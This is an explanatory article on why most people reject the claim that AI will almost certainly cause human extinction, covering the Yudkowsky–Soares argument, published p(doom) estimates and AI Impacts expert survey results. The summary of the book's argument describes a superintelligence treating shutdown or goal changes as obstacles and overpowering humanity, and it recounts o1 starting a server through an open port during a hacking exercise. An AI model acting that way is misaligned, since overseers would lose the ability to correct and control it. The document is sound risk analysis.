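# Why many people reject the claim that AI will almost certainly cause human extinction, and what surveys of experts show

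## What the claim says, and how it differs from saying the risk is serious

People have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity since the 1990s, at first mostly on online forums (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*). The debate now includes company executives, academics and senators, and their answers differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, told a reporter there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him (DT Next, *DoomsdAI*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, thinks such a catastrophe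 is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

Nanda and Yudkowsky disagree a great deal, though both sound alarmed and readers can easily mistake their views for the same one. Nanda's estimate of 10% means humanity will probably survive, while Yudkowsky's 99.5% means it almost certainly will not. Most AI researchers who answer surveys reject the claim that extinction is almost certain, though about half of them put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more.

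News reports often confuse the two positions. In August 2025 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the chance of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. The article *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) adds that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies share his view. Its evidence is that they all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement gives no probability, so someone who thinks the risk is 3% could sincerely sign it.

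### The terms

Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future, though people may still be alive. Extinction entails disempowerment, so a person should give disempowerment at least as high a probability as extinction.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. No such system exists. Alignment here means the technical problem of getting a superintelligent system to pursue the objectives its developers intend, and to keep pursuing them when circumstances change.

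The informal term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", means a person's best guess at the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The term is loosely defined. Some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The deadline also varies, and many speakers give none.

The near-certainty claim is that if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, human extinction is almost certain, with a probability of roughly 90% or more. This is narrower than saying the risk is serious.

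### The argument for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Their institute, MIRI, gives its own version in *The Problem*, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) condenses the book. The argument's premises are as follows.

1. AI will not stop at the human level. The width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas adding computing power to an AI can be a matter of connecting more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AI systems can also help to design better AI systems, which would speed up the climb. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human in three days.

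2. A superintelligence will pursue some goal with great persistence. MIRI does not mean that it will have feelings or desires, only that it will keep steering the world toward a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a small scale: block its plan and it switches plans, but it never stops trying to win. Long and difficult tasks require this kind of persistence, and companies train for it because customers will pay for it. Yudkowsky and Soares see early signs in o1, an OpenAI model. In a hacking exercise it found that the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, so it went in through an open port and started the server itself. For a system with a fixed goal, being switched off is an obstacle, and so is having the goal rewritten.

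3. Developers cannot choose that goal with present methods. They "grow" an AI: an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's aims off the numbers. Training selects for behaviour, and good behaviour can come from many different inner drives. The book's analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and what it produced was a liking for sweetness; their descendants then invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy.

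4. Developers get one real try. Tests on weaker systems, or on a strong system with no actual chance to seize power, do not reveal what it would do with such a chance. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure would kill the engineers.

5. Almost any goal that leaves out human welfare leads to human deaths. Resources and control help with nearly every aim, people need the same land, air and water, and people could also build a rival system. No malice is necessary. Humans bear orangutans no ill will, and clear their forests anyway because they want the land.

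6. In a conflict the superintelligence wins. As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how the victory would come about. A spectator cannot predict Stockfish's moves against a human opponent and can still predict who wins. They call the details "hard calls" and the outcome an "easy call".

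The book's title is the argument's conclusion. A reader who finds all six premises plausible but unproven has reason to call the risk serious, but the claim that extinction is almost certain is justified only if every premise is almost certain.

### What "if anyone builds it" does to the number

The title has two conditions, that somebody builds superintelligence and that they build it in roughly today's way. A sympathetic *Book Review* on GreaterWrong states the second in full, "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques", and the reviewer would still add "probably" before "dies". When Yascha Mounk asked Soares in an interview what the title meant, he also began his answer with the condition.

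Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold that extinction is inevitable. MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle, but thinks finding them could take several generations of researchers, and wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence in the meantime. The last part of their book cites the Cold War and the ozone layer as dangers that humanity handled. Yudkowsky has, however, been pessimistic about whether people will heed the warning, which is a separate question from what a superintelligence would do. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls his post of April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

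A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another happens. To get from the conditional figure to an overall one, multiply by the chance that the condition comes true:

P(extinction from superintelligence) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction, given that someone builds it)

A person might accept the argument and put the chance of extinction at 95% if anyone builds superintelligence, and think there is a 60% chance that anyone ever will. Superintelligence then contributes 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 percentage points, to her overall probability of extinction. In the remaining 40% of cases, nobody builds it, so this particular danger does not arise.

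The multiplication also shows that an overall figure reveals little by itself, because very different estimates can produce the same result. Suppose two people both say 10%. One could accept the near-certainty claim in full, putting the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 95%, but think it has only about a 10.5% chance of ever existing. The other could think it has a 60% chance of existing and, if it does, about a one-in-six chance of killing everyone.

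MIRI's research leadership has published a figure that depends on yet another condition, putting extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. There is presumably some chance that superintelligence proves too hard to build even without a ban, in which case anyone who gives 90% on MIRI's condition has to give slightly more on the condition in the book's title, that someone builds it.

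Adding a deadline also changes the figure. If the person with the 57% estimate thinks 20 of her 60 percentage points for construction fall within the next ten years, her estimate of extinction in that period is 0.20 × 0.95, or 19%, assuming that death follows construction quickly. She can truthfully answer 95%, 57% or 19%, depending on what the interviewer asks, without changing her mind.

The reverse mistake is to read "10% within a decade" as a 10% chance overall. If every later decade carried the same risk, the chance over fifty years would be 1 − 0.9⁵, about 41%. Few people think the risk is constant, so converting a figure to a different time horizon requires asking the person who gave it.

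Soares told RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) that someone born today is a good bet to die from something AI does before finishing high school. This prediction is unconditional and has a deadline of about eighteen years. It also implies a probability, which can be estimated by assuming that nine in ten children would otherwise finish school. If p is the chance of dying from AI first, then for that to be more likely than finishing school, p must be greater than 0.9 × (1 − p), which means more than 47%. This is a strong claim about timing as well as danger, and someone could accept the book's whole argument and still reject this prediction.

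### How the numbers reached the front pages

For years these figures circulated mainly among people who work on AI, until Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the post, along with a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Hubinger said Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

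Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. The article suggests that the post caused shock because people outside AI laboratories didn't hear 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as it can be inside them. They heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

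Both men had qualified their statements. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His famous sentence also uses the word "could", which is compatible with a probability of 2% or 80%.

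The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article misstates Hubinger's time frame as "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. The body of the article correctly gives it as "within the next decade".

### Who gives which figure, for what

Two more sources give figures in the middle of the range. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports what Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC in September 2026. The book's online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from an earlier interview. The table compares the best-known estimates.

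| Person | Figure | Outcome | Condition or horizon | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", not further defined | None stated | Reported September 2026 | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he is talking to | None stated | First meeting, undated | DT Next |
| Nate Soares | At least 95% | Extinction | If current trends continue | August 2025 | *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* |
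| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 2025 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | September 2026 | International Business Times |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | September 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated | September 2026 | The Jerusalem Post |
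| Yann LeCun | No number; far below nuclear war | "Doom", not further defined | None stated | Reported September 2026 | Scribner |

Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are comparable because both concern the death of all humans within ten years, but Amodei's covers more than extinction. In the earlier interview he gave 10 to 25% as the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and described the remaining 75 to 90% as the chance that everything goes fine. His range therefore includes every disaster short of extinction, so his figure for extinction alone can be no higher than 25% and may be much lower.

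International Business Times lists Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's range and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim", namely that the default trajectory is not safe. All four men would probably accept that claim, but they are estimating different things. Amodei's estimate could be higher than Hinton's simply because it covers more.

Hinton alone has given several estimates. MIRI quotes him putting a 10% chance on AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and then saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk "of the existential threat" was more than 50%. He told CNN 10 to 20% in August 2026, and the BBC 10% within a decade in September. It would be a mistake to read the change from 10% in 20 years to 10% in ten as a rough doubling of the yearly risk, because he said in the CNN interview, as Scribner reports, that anybody who estimates such probabilities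 "is really just making a wild guess".

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon's resignation, warns of disempowerment rather than extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano did connect loss of control to deaths. Axios reports that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that then "most people could die". The death of most people would still fall short of extinction, and "could" again leaves the probability open.

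A few statements cannot be placed on the scale. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters in September 2026 that "the risk is ramping up pretty fast", but a rising risk could be at almost any level. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a probability of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He counts that year from the arrival of such AI, so a figure for "by 2036" would also require his forecast of when it will arrive.

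People at the low end seldom give a percentage. LeCun gives a comparison instead and says that any estimate is a wild guess. Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* rejects the book's conclusion and calls its case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The title suggests a figure near zero, but someone can reject an argument for 95% and still believe 5%, so it is hard to say how low the sceptics' estimates are. Published lists of p(doom) figures probably lean high, because people who find the question silly have little reason to give a number.

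### Median and mean

A list of famous people is a poor guide to what a profession believes, so researchers run surveys. Two common ways of summarizing the same survey answers can give figures that differ severalfold.

Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, here 97 ÷ 5 = 19.4%. Nobody gave an answer close to the mean, and most of it comes from the person who said 80%. If she had said 99%, the mean would be 23.2% and the median would still be 5%.

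On questions about extinction, the mean is nearly always higher than the median. No answer can fall below zero, so when most answers are small, any outliers must be high, and they raise the mean. A handful of respondents who share Yampolskiy's view can raise it by several percentage points.

Surveys often report a third summary, the share of people at or above some threshold. Here, two of the five people, or 40%, answered 10% or more. From the same five answers, one journalist could correctly write that the typical respondent says 5%, another that respondents average 19%, and a third that 40% see at least a 10% chance of extinction. The median is the best guide to what a typical respondent thinks. Some people defend the mean because it takes the minority's view into account, and the person who said 80% may know something the others do not.

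## What machine-learning researchers answered, 2016 to 2024

The longest series of answers from researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known result is from 2023, when the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median was 10%.

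The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the figures below are upper limits on what researchers think about extinction alone.

### How the survey works

AI Impacts writes individually to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. According to its *FAQ* on the method, AI Impacts wrote that year to around 20,000 researchers, everyone who had published at the six venues and whose contact details it could find. They are working machine-learning researchers, few of whom specialize in AI risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area of AI.

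AI Impacts tries to limit non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Its invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. AI Impacts also announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays people to take part (the *FAQ* mentions sending $50 each to 2,000 people).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll at Harvard in which the audience answered an adapted version of the ESPAI question before the event began. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, though the wording, answer format and date also differed.

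Before each question goes into the survey, test respondents explain aloud what they think it means and how they arrive at an answer. AI Impacts then gives most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets it ask more questions without making the survey longer for each person. Because the selection is random, the people who answer any one question are still a fair sample of all respondents.

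Every respondent gets two questions that bear on extinction. The first concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents give probabilities for five kinds of long-run outcome from HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. The second question, near the end of the survey, asks directly about extinction or similar disempowerment. It has three versions, one general and two with an added condition such as a time limit, and each respondent sees one.

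### The answers, round by round

| Round | Respondents | Median for extinction or similar | Mean | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI) | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | At least 5% on every version | – | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% (general question) | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% (general question) | 18.3% | 2042 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results. The median probabilities researchers gave for the outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately, and the person with the median answer for one outcome usually didn't have the median answer for another.

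The 2016 round also asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress driven by recursive self-improvement, is broadly correct. Only 12% of respondents rated it "quite likely" (a chance of 81% or more), while half put it at 40% or less. Yudkowsky and Soares's first premise is that AI will go far past the human level. That could happen without an explosion, but it is easier to be sure of the premise if one believes in an explosion, and few of these researchers did.

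The 2022 round repeated most of the questions, and the risk figures hardly moved. By the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for human-level AI (HLMI) had moved thirteen years earlier, but the median answer to the general extinction question was still 5%. Across the four questions about extinction or a comparable outcome, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

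AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 2,778 respondents for 2023, so its description of the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time can't be right. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the details. AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions, the mean was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

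The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer such questions in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%, so the median tends to sit on one of these values and jump to the other when a few people change their minds. In the second round, 51% answered 10% or more, so the median would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead. The two rounds also surveyed researchers who had published in different years, and a smaller share replied to the second. There was probably a real but modest shift towards concern.

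The 2024 answers were also about 21 months old when they appeared, and describe opinion before any of the events of 2026.

### How many researchers could accept near-certainty

Half of these researchers see a serious risk, but that leaves open how many think extinction almost sure. The 2024 figures put a ceiling on the number. Suppose a share *q* of respondents answered 90% or more. To make *q* as large as the mean allows, give everybody else the lowest answer the other figures permit: 0% for the 49% who answered below 10%, exactly 10% for the 25% who answered between 10% and 25%, and exactly 25% for the rest of the top 26%. The mean is then

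90*q* + 25 × (0.26 − *q*) + 10 × 0.25 = 65*q* + 9

and since the actual mean was 18.2, *q* can be at most 9.2 ÷ 65, or about 14%.

The true share must be well below the 14% ceiling, because it is implausible that all the low answers were zeros. A rougher but more realistic estimate assumes that respondents who answered below 10% averaged 3%, those from 10% to 25% averaged 13%, those from 25% to 90% averaged 45%, and those above 90% averaged 95%. These averages match the reported mean if between 3% and 4% of respondents answered above 90%. If those from 25% to 90% averaged 40% instead, the share above 90% is nearly 6%. These averages are guesses, and only the 14% ceiling follows from the reported figures. But it would be hard to find a plausible set of answers in which more than one researcher in ten is nearly certain.

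Respondents in the same round also said which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. That last group included the 9% of all respondents who wanted a "much slower" pace, up from 5%. Anyone sure that superintelligence would kill everyone would presumably be in that 9%, along with people who want much slower progress for milder reasons. Asked about the next thirty years, 46% said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information such as deepfakes.

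The near-certainty claim is conditional on superintelligence being built, but the general ESPAI question has no such condition. The calculation above would therefore miss a researcher who accepts the claim but doubts that superintelligence will ever exist.

The question about the outcomes of HLMI largely avoids this problem, because it asks what HLMI would lead to, however likely the respondent thinks HLMI is. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. None of those people can think that HLMI will almost surely lead to extinction. The remaining 31.7% were not all nearly certain of extinction either. Some rated good and bad outcomes as equally likely, and among those who expected more bad than good, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an *extremely good* outcome. The question is about the long run, so anyone who expects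 a lethal superintelligence to follow HLMI ought to count that as a bad result of HLMI. In principle, though, someone could be hopeful about HLMI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, and still be certain that superintelligence would kill us.

The optimists in these surveys are seldom confident, either. Of the 68.3% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. That is about a third of all respondents. AI Impacts concludes that the 2023 round had few confident optimists or pessimists. Researchers who reject the claim that extinction is almost certain mostly do so because they are unsure how things will turn out, and only a minority are sure that AI will be safe.

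### Who answers, and who doesn't

The most common objection to ESPAI is that the people who didn't reply might have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round may have been biased toward an alarmist view. When Grace (2024) summarized the results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader replied that only 15% of those invited had taken part. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have given different answers if they had.

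AI Impacts replies that 15% is broadly normal or high for a survey of this kind. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be expected to get about 10%. It also points to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers with a response rate of 4%. These comparisons address the charge that the survey was badly run, but not the reader's concern that the sample is skewed, which is possible even with a normal response rate. The rate has also fallen, from somewhat above 15% in 2016 to 10% by 2024.

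Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as the others to take part in the 2024 round. The 51% in the sample would then correspond to about 34% of all the researchers invited. A skew that large would make a real difference, reducing the share from about half to about a third, but it would not eliminate the concern.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is smaller than this. The invitation doesn't mention risk, so most people should not know that extinction will come up until they start the survey. Around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, but they can see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Some recipients recognize AI Impacts or its connections with people who work on AI safety, but AI Impacts says that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates.

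The best evidence on whether alarmed researchers skewed the results comes from respondents who had thought little about AI risk, since they are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey in order to raise alarm about it. The survey asks people how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Just over 10% picked the highest option, which describes the subject as a particular interest, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety specialists among the respondents. Those who picked "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

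This refutes the idea that the 5% came from a crowd of worried enthusiasts. It is weaker evidence against the opposite worry, that researchers who find the subject silly stayed away, because removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't add the missing sceptics. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up roughly 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks that unlikely. Out of every 100 researchers invited in 2023, 15 replied and 85 did not, so 10% of non-respondents would be 8.5 people. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. AI Impacts says that the answer at that point was still 5% on the direct extinction questions.

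AI Impacts also measured other differences between respondents and non-respondents by looking up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied in 2023. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only around a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher than that of other respondents, so their lower response rate probably made the overall estimate slightly too low. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Korzekwa and co-authors conclude that most groups responded at similar rates. This kind of check can find a skew by sex or region, but not a skew by opinion within those groups.

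The usual criticism of these surveys is that worried researchers are over-represented. If so, the share who accept near-certainty is even lower among researchers in general than in the sample. Even starting from the 14% ceiling, people near certainty could make up half of the profession only if they were about six times less likely to answer than everyone else. Nothing in the record suggests this. AI Impacts' impression is that people in the AI safety community are often enthusiastic about the survey, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation.

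A second complaint, that many respondents skipped the extinction questions, is based on a misunderstanding. Only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 answered the general question because the rest received one of the other two versions. Of all respondents, 97% answered one of the two types of question that mention extinction, and 95% answered the other.

About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which those who dropped out were the least worried. If 100 people started and five dropped out, the middle person of the original group, fiftieth from the bottom, would be forty-fifth among the 95 who stayed, at roughly the 47th percentile. The answer there is also 5%, so the median for the original group would still be 5%.

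According to Portfolio, AI Impacts acknowledges in its 2024 paper that researchers at frontier companies, the few firms that build the most advanced systems, are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Reminders and payments can't fix this, since a person who publishes nothing never gets on the list. The 2023 data are partly reassuring, because respondents in industry and in academia both had medians of at least 5%. But "industry" covers far more than the frontier companies, so these medians are little evidence of whether frontier staff are more or less worried than their colleagues elsewhere.

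AI Impacts, which ran the survey and gave nearly all of the replies above, is not a neutral pollster. Its blog includes a post titled *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*. The organization answers the charge that it shapes results to please its funders by saying that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to put the bias back in. A better reason to trust the figures is that other people can check them, since AI Impacts has published a reanalysis of the 2023 round with open-source code.

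The answers are not necessarily accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the numbers are highly reliable. It defends the survey as evidence that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to deny this, and if they had been right, everyone else would have had a good reason to relax. The survey shows just as clearly that people who work in AI don't, as a group, expect extinction.

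### How "5%" became something else

When the 2023 paper appeared in January 2024, Scientific American noted that most headlines were versions of the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. A typical one was Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The researchers did not agree on that figure. It was the median answer, and the mean of 16.2% shows that some answers were far higher, but a reader would naturally take 5% for an agreed estimate. The headline also leaves out disempowerment, so it attributes to researchers a belief about extinction that many of them may not hold.

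The figure is also easy to misread as a head count, as in "5% of researchers think AI will wipe us out". The 5% is the middle respondent's estimate of the risk, not the share of researchers who expect the worst. The misreading makes the other 95% sound unconcerned, but more than a third of respondents gave at least 10% on every one of the four questions. The head count may happen to be close to true, since the rough guesses above put the share of researchers near certainty in the 2024 round not far from 5%, but the median is no evidence for it.

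TIME accurately reported that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe outcomes. This wording makes clear that the 5% is a probability, that it is a minimum for more than half of the respondents, and that the outcome is broader than extinction. In the 2024 round, about half of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of such outcomes.

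## How the wording of a question changes the answer

ESPAI's direct question about extinction or similar disempowerment has three versions, which differ in the cause or the time limit. The cause is "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control version. The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general wording.

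Grace and colleagues give the results for 2022 and 2023. For 2024, Portfolio reports the result for the general version of the question and the mean of all the answers pooled. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives the pooled median in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

| Version | Round | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ("future AI advances") | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
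| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% |
| Loss of control ("human inability to control") | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year ("within the next 100 years") | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| All three pooled | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

### Why the narrower question got the higher answer

The general question covers every scenario that the loss-of-control question does, because if people lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction. It also covers cases where control is not the problem, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI to design a virus. The general question should therefore get a higher answer, but it got a lower one in both 2022 and 2023.

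Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any one person's answers. The groups were chosen at random and would have given nearly the same answers to the same question, so the gap must come from the wording or from chance. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points was in the same direction, though it could more easily be due to chance because the groups were much smaller.

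The Harvard poll in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* added a parenthetical about "unimpeded" AI development to the general question. This may have raised the answers, but the poll also surveyed different people. Because people were not randomly assigned to one wording or the other, no calculation can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who was asked.

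The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect of wording among researchers, because answers cluster at 5% and 10%. The mean for loss of control was about a fifth higher than the mean for AI in general, but even this understates the inconsistency, because the general answer should have been the higher of the two. In the same round, 73% of respondents who rated a list of AI scenarios thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern, so most of them presumably see routes to disaster other than loss of control. If such routes made up a quarter of the total risk, a group that gave 19.4% for loss of control should have given about 26% (19.4 ÷ 0.75) for AI in general.

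Psychologists had seen this pattern long before ESPAI. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which some people estimated the chance of a deadly flood somewhere in North America, and others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The earthquake version, which gave people a concrete cause to picture, got higher estimates, even though a flood in California is also a flood in North America.

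Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a general account. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description brings a certain amount of evidence to mind, which the theory calls its support, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Spelling out what a description includes tends to raise its support, by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or making them easier to imagine. If A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, the theory says that s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). The parts together get at least as much support as the whole does when nobody mentions them.

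Suppose a researcher reads "future AI advances" and thinks of better coding assistants and medical scanners. She gives extinction 5 units of support and survival 95, so she answers 5%. If she had read "human inability to control" instead, she would have immediately thought of a particular way for things to go wrong. She might then have given extinction 10 units against the same 95 and answered 9.5%. Support theory allows a part to get more support than the whole, as in this example, but doesn't require it. Its standard, milder prediction is that separate estimates for the parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole.

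Some respondents may instead have misread the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control advanced AI. The answer to that can reasonably be higher than the answer to the general question. Asking another random group about extinction from AI advances "through loss of control or in any other way" would help distinguish the two explanations. This longer wording should raise the general answer if support theory is right, but leave it unchanged if misreading is the whole explanation.

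AI Impacts cautiously says that the median researcher in 2023 gave *at least* 5%, because someone who sees a 5% risk from one cause, or within one century, must see at least that much risk overall. By the same logic, the loss-of-control answers would justify "at least 10%". But the general answers imply that the risk from loss of control is no more than 5%, and the data don't show which group's answer should be revised.

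The answers to the 100-year version are easier to reconcile with those to the general question. The risk within 100 years should be no higher than the risk with no deadline, and the mean answer was slightly lower, at 14.4% against 16.2%. Taken at face value, these figures place nearly nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "far-fetched" that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away, and most respondents seem to agree. However, many of them may have paid little attention to the deadline.

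### Forecasts of dates show a larger effect

Researchers are just as inconsistent about when machines will be able to do everything people do, a subject closer to their own work. ESPAI asks some respondents when HLMI, which it defines by *tasks*, will arrive. It asks others about full automation of labour, when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

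| Round | HLMI 50% likely by | Full automation 50% likely by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
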